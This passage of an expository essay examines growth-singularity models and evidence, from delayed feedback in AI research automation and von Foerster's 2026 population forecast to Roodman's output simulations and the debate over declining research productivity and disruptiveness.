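Ord expects AI to follow something like this sequence: exponential growth at the pace of human research, acceleration as AI shortens the loop, faster exponential growth at the pace of machines, and finally a plateau. Before the faster exponential begins, the growth rate is still rising but by less each year, so the line of 1/g bends away from zero. A straight-line forecast made during the acceleration would therefore wrongly predict a date for infinite growth.

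The result also holds when progress is continuous instead of divided into generations. This matters because AI companies update their tools and training methods all the time, and many loops overlap. Ord finds that a continuous equation with a fixed delay, in which today's progress depends on the technology of some months ago, cannot produce a singularity either.

Burtsev calculates how much a delay slows the feedback. His "reproduction number" R is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, or λη/β in the notation used here. When R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones later. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the advantage from an extra improvement can at most double every six months, however many researchers and chips a company adds. Only a shorter delay or a higher R raises that limit.

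The choice of scale for technology is another problem. Chess programs improve roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating, the standard score for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord points out that the same progress can look accelerating on one scale and not on another, but that a singularity appears on both if each scale goes to infinity whenever the other does. For example, if we measure technology by A² instead of A, the growth rate doubles and the line of 1/g becomes half as high and half as steep, but it reaches zero on the same date.

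Ord is cautious about what the data can show, because whether a singularity occurs depends on f(A) or the generation times all the way up, and data cover only a finite stretch. Faster progress in one range can make up for slow progress in another. He still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence against one. He also recommends looking at how those returns are changing.

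### When old inventions go out of use

Growth can also be hyperbolic if new inventions come from pairing old ones, although forgetting can prevent this. The number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of inventions, N. If a fixed share of pairs works out, dN/dt is proportional to N², which is the case p = 2.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted a curve of this kind to the total number of US patents since 1980. The best fit had an exponent slightly above 2 and a singularity in 2027. By the formula for g, the total should have been growing by about 5% a year in 2010 and by almost 90% a year one year before the singularity. No such acceleration has happened. Solé and colleagues had noted that the choice of period was difficult and that changes in patent office policy affected the counts. They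 found an exponent of about 1 over the industrial revolution and about 0.5 from then until the late twentieth century, neither of which leads to a singularity.

Solé and colleagues were mainly interested in why such a forecast might fail. In the simple model, inventors are as likely to use a steam engine as last year's microchip. Solé and colleagues let older inventions drop out of use, measuring an invention's age by how many others have appeared since. They also let each new invention combine k old ones instead of two.

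In one version, usefulness fades with age according to a power law with exponent γ (gamma), so very old inventions still find an occasional use. The usable stock then grows as N^(1−γ), and combining k items from it gives

dN/dt proportional to N^(k(1−γ))

So p = k(1−γ), and a singularity requires k > 1/(1−γ). With pairs (k = 2), γ must be below 0.5. If γ is 0.6, pairs give an exponent of 0.8 and growth slows, while combinations of three (k = 3) give an exponent of 1.2, which produces a singularity.

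In another version, an invention's usefulness fades exponentially, so old inventions in effect disappear. The usable stock stops growing at a certain size, so the number of new inventions per year levels off too, however many items each one combines. The total number of inventions grows almost hyperbolically at first, before much has gone out of use, and linearly later. If each invention combines two items, the growth rate peaks when the total is about 1.3 times the maximum usable stock.

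The hyperbolic phase can last a long time. In an example calculated by Solé and colleagues, growth starts in 1750, and in 1963 the oldest inventions are still over 90% as likely to be used as the newest. By 2020 the chance for the oldest is close to zero. In such a world, two centuries of data could fit a hyperbola even though no singularity was coming.

The result depends on how inventions age. If they went out of use after a fixed number of years instead of after a fixed number of later inventions, a singularity would remain possible, because shortly before it almost all inventions would be recent. Obsolescence removes the singularity only if faster innovation also makes inventions obsolete faster. That seems plausible for microchips and less so for mathematics.

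### Feedback loops that close late

In all these examples, the feedback operates from the start. If the feedback loop has not yet closed, past growth is much less useful for predicting future growth, because the equation that describes growth will change when the loop closes.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study how growth depends on the share of work that machines do. (One of them is the Charles Jones of the idea production function.)

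In their model, research consists of many tasks, and extra work on some cannot easily make up for a shortage of work on others. When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. In the extreme case where every task is needed in a fixed proportion, the same people can do research twice as fast when machines do half of the tasks, ten times as fast when machines do 90%, and a hundred times as fast when they do 99%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the speed of research, just as automating the first 50% does.

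This can produce steady growth. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year. Effective research effort then rises by about 2% a year, even though the number of people stays the same. With β = 1, technology also grows by about 2% a year. Machines do 87% of research tasks after a century and 98% after two, and technology is still growing by about 2% a year.

Once the last task is automated, research effort depends only on the number of machines. Better technology then makes the economy richer, and a richer economy builds more machines. Aghion and colleagues prove that this loop drives output to infinity at a finite date if β is below 1, which can hold even while ideas are getting harder to find. An observer with only the growth figures from before full automation would have had no warning.

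The steadiness comes from the assumption that tasks are poor substitutes. Aghion and colleagues also consider tasks that are easier to substitute, as in Jones's model of partial automation. In that model, growth rises well before automation reaches the threshold for a singularity. The threshold is one third of tasks if β is one half, output is proportional to technology, and the same share of tasks is automated in research as in the rest of the economy. How early an explosion would show therefore depends heavily on how essential the least automated parts of research are.

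Aghion and colleagues draw a sceptical lesson from the same mechanism. Growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however good we become at everything else. If a few essential tasks can never be automated, the feedback loop stays incomplete.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this kind of analysis to several research fields where progress in one can speed up progress in another. For example, better software can speed up chip research, and better chips can speed up software research. They call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Their condition for explosive growth is that the combined strength of the two loops exceeds the diminishing returns to ideas.

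Because the threshold applies to the fields' combined strength, no single field has to pass it alone. Burtsev shows the same for research organisations. Two laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.6 cannot sustain an acceleration separately. If each also passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.5, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1 and can sustain one.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and only 5% of research in other fields was. The 5% figure is striking because AI would not have to run laboratories and factories for the wider loop to contribute.

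The simulation makes the large assumption that software research is fully automated. The six years it takes start from that assumption and do not estimate when AI companies will reach full automation. Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, because those tasks are then automated before their scarcity can hold research back. Their disagreement with Aghion and colleagues is therefore about how quickly the last human tasks are automated.

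Money could also limit the economic loop. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) shows that if lenders and investors supply capital only in proportion to what a company already has, and charge for it, capital can grow at most exponentially. An explosion also requires that chip factories, electricity supply and data connections not run short. The limit on capital applies to growth through investment, but it would not stop software from improving on existing chips.

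Ord's argument about delays also applies here. A true singularity in six years would need infinitely many rounds of feedback in that time, but each round that involves new chipmaking equipment takes years. The six years are better read as the time until growth becomes so fast that some delay left out of the model limits it.

Growth may look ordinary for some time even after the loop passes its threshold. If λ = 1, β = 0.5 and outside growth in research effort is 5% a year, technology growth settles at 10% a year. AI then begins to contribute, so research effort also rises with technology. The table compares two values of η, the response of research effort to technology, one just below the threshold of 0.5 and one just above it. It leaves out any immediate jump in research effort.

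| | η = 0.4 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 10% | 10% |
| After 1 year | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| After 5 years | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| In the long run | settles at 50% | singularity after 36 years |

After a year, the two differ by a fifth of a percentage point. Burtsev therefore regards fast growth as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that feedback has become self-amplifying. Generous funding can produce rapid progress when feedback is weak, and progress can start slowly even when feedback is strong.

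The alternative is to measure the parts of the loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues show that acceleration sustains itself when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. In the table, the first is 2 and the other two multiply to η, so the product is 0.8 in one column and 1.2 in the other. They think estimating this product and extrapolating when it might cross 1 is arguably the most important empirical task in judging whether such an acceleration will occur.

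## Long historical series of population and output

Since 1960, researchers have looked for signs of a singularity in the growth of world population and output. They fit an accelerating curve to centuries or millennia of estimates and extend it to the date when it reaches infinity. Their dates range from 2026 to 2078, and the earliest has now passed.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that crowding slows the growth of most species because individuals compete for food, but that people can communicate and so form coalitions against nature. A larger human population might then be better at keeping its members alive, and growth would speed up as numbers rose.

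The best-fitting curve was

N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where the years count down to late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The feedback exponent p is almost exactly 2, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, and each doubling takes half the time that remains. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

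The table compares the curve with what happened next. Growth rates are yearly averages since the row above.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | – | – |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6.0 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
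| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion | 8.5% | 1.2% |

By the start of 2026 the curve had passed 200 billion. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations estimate that Pielke (2026) cites in *Doomsday Friday*.

For three decades the forecast did well. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports, notes that it beat the projections of professional demographers in the 1960s and 1970s. Population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, as Willms (2010) points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

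The growth rate had started falling much earlier, after peaking at 2.1% in 1968. It was below the rate on the curve from the mid-1970s and is now half its peak. Anyone comparing only population totals would have noticed the end of the acceleration about 20 years late.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find the same turning point by plotting the reciprocal of the growth rate. The reciprocal falls in a nearly straight line towards 2026 from the late seventeenth century until about 1966, then rises. They smoothed the population estimates before calculating growth, which may partly explain why the line is so straight.

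Demographers objected from the start. One obvious flaw, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Human generation times have a minimum, which rules out a singularity, but this limit doesn't explain why growth slowed in the 1970s, when doubling still took more than 30 years.

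Von Foerster and colleagues hoped that people would prevent the outcome. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a form of social control that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although no such worldwide control exists.

### More people, more ideas

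Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the acceleration an economic explanation. He combined two assumptions:

- **More people have more ideas.** If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people make technology advance twice as fast.
- **Technology limits population.** Before modern times, better farming made people richer only for a while. They had more surviving children until income per person fell back to subsistence.

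Technology advances in proportion to population under the first assumption, and population grows as fast as technology allows under the second. Together they make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which again means p = 2.

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested the second assumption by comparing pre-industrial societies whose land differed in productivity. Better land and technology led to larger populations but not to significantly higher income per person, as the assumption requires.

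Kremer mainly tested whether growth was proportional to population. The table gives a rough version of this test, using his population figures as listed in a paper by the economist Brad De Long, hosted by the research organisation Equitable Growth. The typical population is the geometric mean of the populations at the start and end of each period. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant.

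| Period | Typical population | Growth per year | Growth per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 10,000 BCE | 0.7 million | 0.00035% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 to 1000 BCE | 14 million | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| 1000 BCE to year 1 | 92 million | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| Year 1 to 1000 | 212 million | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 336 million | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 553 million | 0.21% | 0.04% |
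| 1750 to 1850 | 930 million | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| 1850 to 1950 | 1.7 billion | 0.73% | 0.04% |

The last column varies tenfold, so the growth rate is only loosely proportional to population. In the first millennium CE, population grew about a third as fast as in the millennium before, although it was more than twice as large. But over the whole span, both population and its growth rate rose more than 2,000-fold. Kremer argues that this is hard to explain if technology advances independently of population.

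The last column also shows no lasting rise. The growth rate rose enormously, but if the number of inventors was proportional to population, progress per inventor ended about where it began.

Kremer's other test compares societies that had no technological contact with each other, such as those that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. The societies that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is useful because, in a single world series, anything else that increased over the millennia would also correlate with faster growth. But there are only a handful of isolated societies to compare, and those with more people usually had more land and resources too.

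### A slowdown as a sign of the singularity

Johansen and Sornette returned to the question in 2001, when population growth had been slowing for 30 years. They used data on population and world output from year 0 to 1998, and share price indices going back as far as 1790. All of these had grown faster than exponentially, and Johansen and Sornette concluded that all were heading for the same critical date of 2052, give or take ten years.

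The estimated date of the singularity depends heavily on the method. Johansen and Sornette found that many curves fitted almost equally well. For population, they got reasonable fits with the singularity fixed at 2030, 2040 and 2050. When they estimated the date from the data instead, they got about 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that become faster as the singularity approaches. Extra adjustable terms will usually improve a fit to so few points, whether or not the oscillations are real.

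The agreement between the dates implied by population and output is also less impressive than it looks, because the output series is partly calculated from population. Hanson (2000) explains that De Long, who compiled the output series, had no direct estimates for a long middle stretch of history, so he inferred output per person from the population growth rate.

Johansen and Sornette suggest that the slowdown in population growth shows that the transition to a new regime has begun. The growth rate peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their critical date, a gap of only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied. In physical systems, finite size and friction round off a singularity shortly before the critical point, and they suggest that the same is happening to humanity.

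Johansen and Sornette took the slowdown in growth as support for an approaching singularity, but continued acceleration would have supported it too, so it is hard to see what could refute their claim. Physicists can test such a claim because they can calculate from theory how far from the critical point rounding should begin in a system of a given size. Johansen and Sornette calculated their 4% from a peak that had already happened, so it doesn't provide that kind of test.

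Their claim of a shared date is easier to test. The claim fails if output and share prices grow steadily until 2062 with no abrupt change, provided that someone defines "abrupt" beforehand. Slower population growth alone should not count as support for it, because that slowdown had already happened when they made the forecast and has other explanations.

### A curve that changes around 1700

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found that no single hyperbola fits population estimates for the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 2023.

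Until about 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially at less than 0.04% a year. Growth then accelerated gently, and the hyperbola that fits the estimates up to 1700 has a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, and population began to follow a new hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

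Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of their singularity to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. On Yakovenko's fit, an observer with all the figures up to 1700 would have missed by more than a thousand years. In Birchenall's example of the opposite error, someone in 200 BCE who extended the growth of the preceding millennia would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The predicted date therefore seems to have been much less stable than the 1960 calculation suggested.

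Yakovenko also replaces the infinity with a peak, using a formula from quantum physics for two lines that approach each other without crossing. On his curve, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He argues that growth cannot keep accelerating once its timescale becomes comparable to a human lifespan.

This forecast already looks doubtful. The United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion for 2026 is above the maximum it predicts, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The formula also makes the decline mirror the rise, but the history of growing populations provides no evidence that it will.

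### World output as a random process

Roodman studied total world output because he thinks it measures the capacity to innovate better than population does. His series, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE (4 million people producing $400 each) to about $74 trillion in 2019.

He first shows how ordinary economic assumptions lead to acceleration. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again. If each unit of output adds one unit to every input, the economy develops as follows.

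| Generation | Output at the start | Technology at the start | Growth of technology | Growth per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 200% | 50% |
| 3 | 36 | 6 | 600% | 17% |

Because research spending rises with output, the last column measures research productivity, which falls while growth accelerates. The same happens in the theoretical case where research effort grows with technology.

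Real history is less smooth, so Roodman used an equation in which the growth rate tends to rise with output, but random shocks push output up or down and later growth starts from the new level. He fitted it to the historical series and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Output exploded before 3000 BCE in one of them and still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

In projections starting from 10,000 BCE, the median date of the explosion was 1527. In projections starting from actual output in 2019, it was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The chance that growth would never explode was practically zero.

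These figures are less certain than the range suggests, because it accounts for random events and errors in fitting the equation, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up faster than they renew, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. Past acceleration therefore need not lead to a long explosion, even in a model that reproduces the acceleration.

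Roodman also tested how well the equation predicted historical output. For each of a series of dates, he fitted it only to the earlier figures, simulated output up to that date and checked where the actual figure ranked among the simulated ones. If the equation were right, these ranks would be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the equation had by then been fitted to data that included earlier industrial growth. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. Growth was faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and has recently been slower and steadier than it predicted.

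The recent shortfall can be measured against the simple hyperbola that Roodman draws through the same series, which has its singularity in 2047. On this curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about 60 times as much nine years later, so p is roughly 1.56. Output should have grown about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, growing an average of 3.7% a year. The curve's growth rate was 6.4% a year by 2019 and is more than 8% in 2026.

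Roodman takes the failures seriously but doesn't think they settle the question. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and the present one could be a pause of a century or so.

### Guesses and jumps

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim that growth accelerated steadily from the start of farming until the twentieth century. There are two main objections to this claim.

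Much of the early data is guesswork. Roodman quotes the compilers of a widely used set of population estimates, who wrote that they hadn't just pulled numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." Estimates of early output are weaker still, because most are population estimates multiplied by a constant, on the assumption that everyone lived near subsistence. De Long warns that agreement between different authorities on population does not make their figures correct. A model's good fit to 12,000 years of data may therefore depend on a few assumptions that the compilers shared.

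The other objection is that growth may have jumped a few times, with long steady periods in between. If farming brought one jump and industry another, and each new period was faster and shorter than the last, the whole record would look like one smooth hyperbola on a suitable graph. Roodman's graph gives the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before 2047 the same width as the period from 100 to 10 years before it, so the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on a straight line.

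Several of the results above fit the idea of jumps. Yakovenko needed a new curve around 1700, and Roodman's equation could not account for the nineteenth century. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues found long stretches of roughly exponential growth, including 5500 to 1700 BCE and 1100 to 1680 CE, with periods of acceleration between some of them. But a feedback loop between people and ideas explains why growth was faster in each period than in the last, which jumps without a cause do not. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky's best guess is that accelerating growth fits the past reasonably well, though ambiguously.

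If growth follows a smooth hyperbola, its rate rises noticeably before another acceleration. If growth jumps, its rate could stay steady right up to the next jump, whose date would be hard to predict from the growth record alone.

### The broken loop

Defenders of the hyperbolic model usually argue that one of its links broke. In Kremer's loop, better technology leads to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. During the demographic transition, death rates fell, and then families began to choose fewer children even as they became richer. More output no longer led to more people, so the loop stopped reinforcing itself.

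Like Johansen and Sornette's explanation, this one preserves the model after a failed forecast, but it has independent support. Data on birth rates and incomes show that the link between output and population has broken down in one country after another. The theory also implies that if research effort no longer rises automatically with technology, growth should stop accelerating and may settle at a steady rate.

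But the broken link cannot be the whole explanation. The number of researchers kept growing quickly after the 1960s because countries educated more people and employed a larger share of them in research. Growth in the leading economies still didn't accelerate, which led Jones to think that ideas were also getting harder to find.

AI could restore the feedback loop between output and research. Industrial machines partly made up for slower population growth by letting each worker produce more. But they didn't come up with ideas, so building more of them did not speed up research in the way that having more people once did. If AI systems can do research, money can buy more researchers without waiting for the population to grow. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

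The argument holds only if AI can replace researchers across most of their work and returns to research are high enough for the new loop to accelerate. Even then, past growth would not reveal the date of a singularity, so there is no special reason to expect one in 2030 or 2047. The new loop would have its own speed and bottlenecks. A child takes about two decades to become a researcher, while a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power to run it.

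### Why past growth does not reveal the returns to research

Suppose that research effort is proportional to population, N, and that population rises with technology as A^η. The idea production function then gives a population growth rate of

g proportional to N^(λ − β/η)

Fitting a curve to population data can identify only the overall exponent, p − 1, so it cannot separate λ, the effect of adding researchers, from β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

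Von Foerster and colleagues' fit gives an exponent of about 1. If λ is at most 1, then λ must be 1 and β must be 0, so ideas don't get harder to find. Johansen and Sornette's fit with a free date, which covers almost the same two thousand years, gives an exponent of about 0.5. The historical series fits two explanations of this lower exponent equally well. Either λ = 1 and β/η = 0.5, so ideas get harder to find, or λ = 0.5 and β = 0, so researchers duplicate each other's work but ideas don't get harder to find. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow down in the first case and continue at the same rate in the second.

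Using population as a proxy for research effort is a further guess. Nobody knows how many people were trying to improve technology in 1500, or how much of their time they spent on it. If the share of all people's time spent this way doubled each time population (N) quadrupled, research effort grew as N^1.5. Research productivity would then have halved with every fourfold rise in population, even if the growth rate was exactly proportional to population.

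World output has an additional problem, because it also grows when poorer countries adopt existing technology. Roodman points out that China and other countries have recently added to global growth in this way. Such growth can continue for decades without any change in the returns to new research, and it must slow as these countries catch up, whatever happens at the frontier.

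## Patents, inventions and research productivity across the economy

Counts of inventions, patents and scientific papers measure what researchers produce more directly than population or world output does, and several of these counts seem to show innovation slowing down.

### Inventions per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. This rate rose until the nineteenth century and then fell. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people and falls to about 6 by 2000. The number of patents granted to US residents per capita peaked in 1916.

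Huebner, a physicist, concluded that technology was approaching the limit of what is economically feasible. He estimated that it had reached 85% of that limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. He argued that without a limit, innovation per person would rise exponentially, because each generation has more technology to build on.

That prediction holds only if existing technology helps researchers more than the loss of easy ideas hinders them. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, innovation per person falls even when technology has no ceiling, and it can also fall on the way to a singularity. Total innovation worldwide can still rise. On Huebner's curve, it rose from about 21 events a year in 1873 to about 41 in 1980, because population grew faster than the rate per person fell.

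His evidence for a ceiling is also weak, because his curve with a ceiling is still close to an exponential without one. He treated the running total of events as the level of technology and fitted an exponential of 0.7% a year to the period from 1453 to 1873. On a scale where the ceiling is 100, the exponential reaches about 90 in 2004, more than a century after the supposed peak, and his curve with a ceiling reaches 85.

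Most critics objected to the list of events. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who called it arbitrary. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation. John Smart, who studied accelerating change, thought that much innovation now happens out of sight, for example in the computing used to design and build a car. Huebner replied that a development is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology do not notice it.

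Huebner admitted that the choice of events was subjective but thought the list was useful as long as the compilers applied the same standard throughout. That is hard to do. The book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, and Huebner thought that later missions might count as marginal improvements. Compilers also know less about which recent inventions will matter. A book has limited space, so a tenfold rise in invention would probably not produce ten times as many entries.

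World population is a doubtful denominator too. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's people. Huebner had anticipated this objection, and it was one reason he looked at US patents per US resident. But Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports that this rate, after falling to half its peak by 1985, recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999, and that Smart put the latest figures at 95%.

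### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

A more recent approach uses citations to judge how much each new work changes its field. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive Over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied it to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later authors cite. For each paper, it sorts the works of the next five years into those that cite the paper but none of its references (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite only the references (R). The index is then

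CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later authors cite the paper but not the work that came before it, which suggests that the paper made the earlier work obsolete. For example, if F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2, the index is 0.4.

According to the University of Minnesota's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*, the average disruptiveness of papers fell between 1945 and 2010, with declines ranging from 92% in the social sciences to 100% in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field.

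Missing data can produce such a decline. If a database has lost the references of the paper in the example, no paper can appear to cite them, so B and R become zero, F becomes 8, and the index jumps from 0.4 to 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with an index of exactly 1. A fault in the plotting software had left them out of the original graphs of the score distribution, but the averages included them. Most of those whose references Holst and colleagues could check had none on record. In a random sample of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references in the original documents. Such errors are more common in older records. Without these entries, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks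 substantially for patents.

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, found a related problem. Park and colleagues had left out all citations to patents from before 1976. One patent from 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, all from 1958 to 1974, so in Park and colleagues' data it cites none. The average index for patents falls from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010 without the old citations, but only from 0.09 to 0.05 with them, so the omission explains 88% of the decline.

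Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline remains when they apply their critics' correction for works with no recorded references. In that analysis, the index for papers falls by 0.08 between 1945 and 2010. This is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but most papers score close to zero, so a change this size would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the top 7%. For patents, the correction does not fully resolve Macher and colleagues' objection, because a patent missing only some of its references can still score too high.

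*Nature* published both sides of the dispute on 12 August 2026. Holst's university, VUB in Brussels, gives the title of the critics' article as *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, which is a weaker claim than the critics made in 2024. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that a fifth of the works in the critics' data were editorials, book reviews and other items that were not research.

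Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that the index is biased over time because the growing amount of work available to cite lowers the average score, whether or not research has changed. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that in the group's reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. But Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive, and most point to a decline. The studies cover products, legal cases and music as well as papers and patents. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this inventory, so it is not an independent assessment.

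For patents, most of the original decline was an error of measurement. For papers, some decline probably remains, but its size is uncertain.

Even a real decline in the average CD index would be weak evidence for or against a singularity. The average can fall simply because routine papers multiply while the number of breakthroughs stays the same. Macher and colleagues find that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially since 2008. Disruption is also different from progress. In Solé and colleagues' model of inventions that combine older ones, growth is more explosive when old inventions stay in use, and a low CD index means that researchers still cite the older work.

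### What a count can show without a measure of effort

A count of innovations can show whether output is speeding up, which it must do at some point before a singularity. Judging whether researchers are becoming more productive also requires knowing how many there are, because the same count could come from a few researchers or many. Dividing by population only partly solves this, since the share of people doing research has changed so much.

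Even the growth rate is uncertain unless we know how much progress each item represents. If every patent improves technology by the same percentage, a constant number of patents a year means exponential growth, and a rising number means the growth rate is increasing. If every patent adds the same absolute amount, a constant number means linear growth. Bloom and colleagues note that patent figures for most of the twentieth century fit the first interpretation. The recovery in US patenting after 1985 fits it less well, because productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s but did not stay high.

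### Measuring both sides

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so they can measure research output by the growth rate instead of counting ideas.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output in the US economy by the growth of total factor productivity, averaged over each decade to smooth out recessions. Its measure of research effort starts with investment in intellectual property, which is mainly research and development but also includes software, books and films. The paper divides this spending by the average earnings of male college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Rising salaries therefore do not count as rising effort. If companies run out of talented people and hire weaker ones at lower pay, the weaker ones count for less.

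Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, research effort by this measure rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, since productivity would have fallen 23-fold even if growth had stayed constant. The slowdown in growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

For the economy as a whole, the fall might only mean that researchers had spread out over more products, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for individual technologies. They got the 18-fold rise in computer chip researchers between 1971 and 2014 by adding up the relevant research spending of dozens of semiconductor companies and equipment makers. Other choices of which spending to include give factors between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel would give 347, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's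 research. An incomplete measure of early effort can therefore greatly exaggerate the decline in research productivity.

In medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life that better treatment saved with the number of clinical trials. In 1985, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that had fallen to just over one year.

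These figures give the exponent β, which is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. The table gives the estimates from the 2017 version of the paper, with a range for crops because Bloom and colleagues counted crop research in two ways.

| What improved | Research productivity, change per year | β |
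|---|---|---|
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Sales of 469 companies | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell fast for chips even though β is low, because the industry expanded its research quickly. The company data in the last row are less reliable evidence, since a company's sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. About 12% of the companies had rising research productivity.

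### What falling research productivity rules out

These estimates assume that λ is 1, meaning that researchers do not duplicate one another's work. If λ is instead 0.5, a 23-fold rise in effort should have made growth only 4.8 times faster. Growth actually became 1.8 times slower, so ideas must have become about 8.6 times harder to find, rather than 41 times. This lowers β for the economy from 3.4 to about 2.

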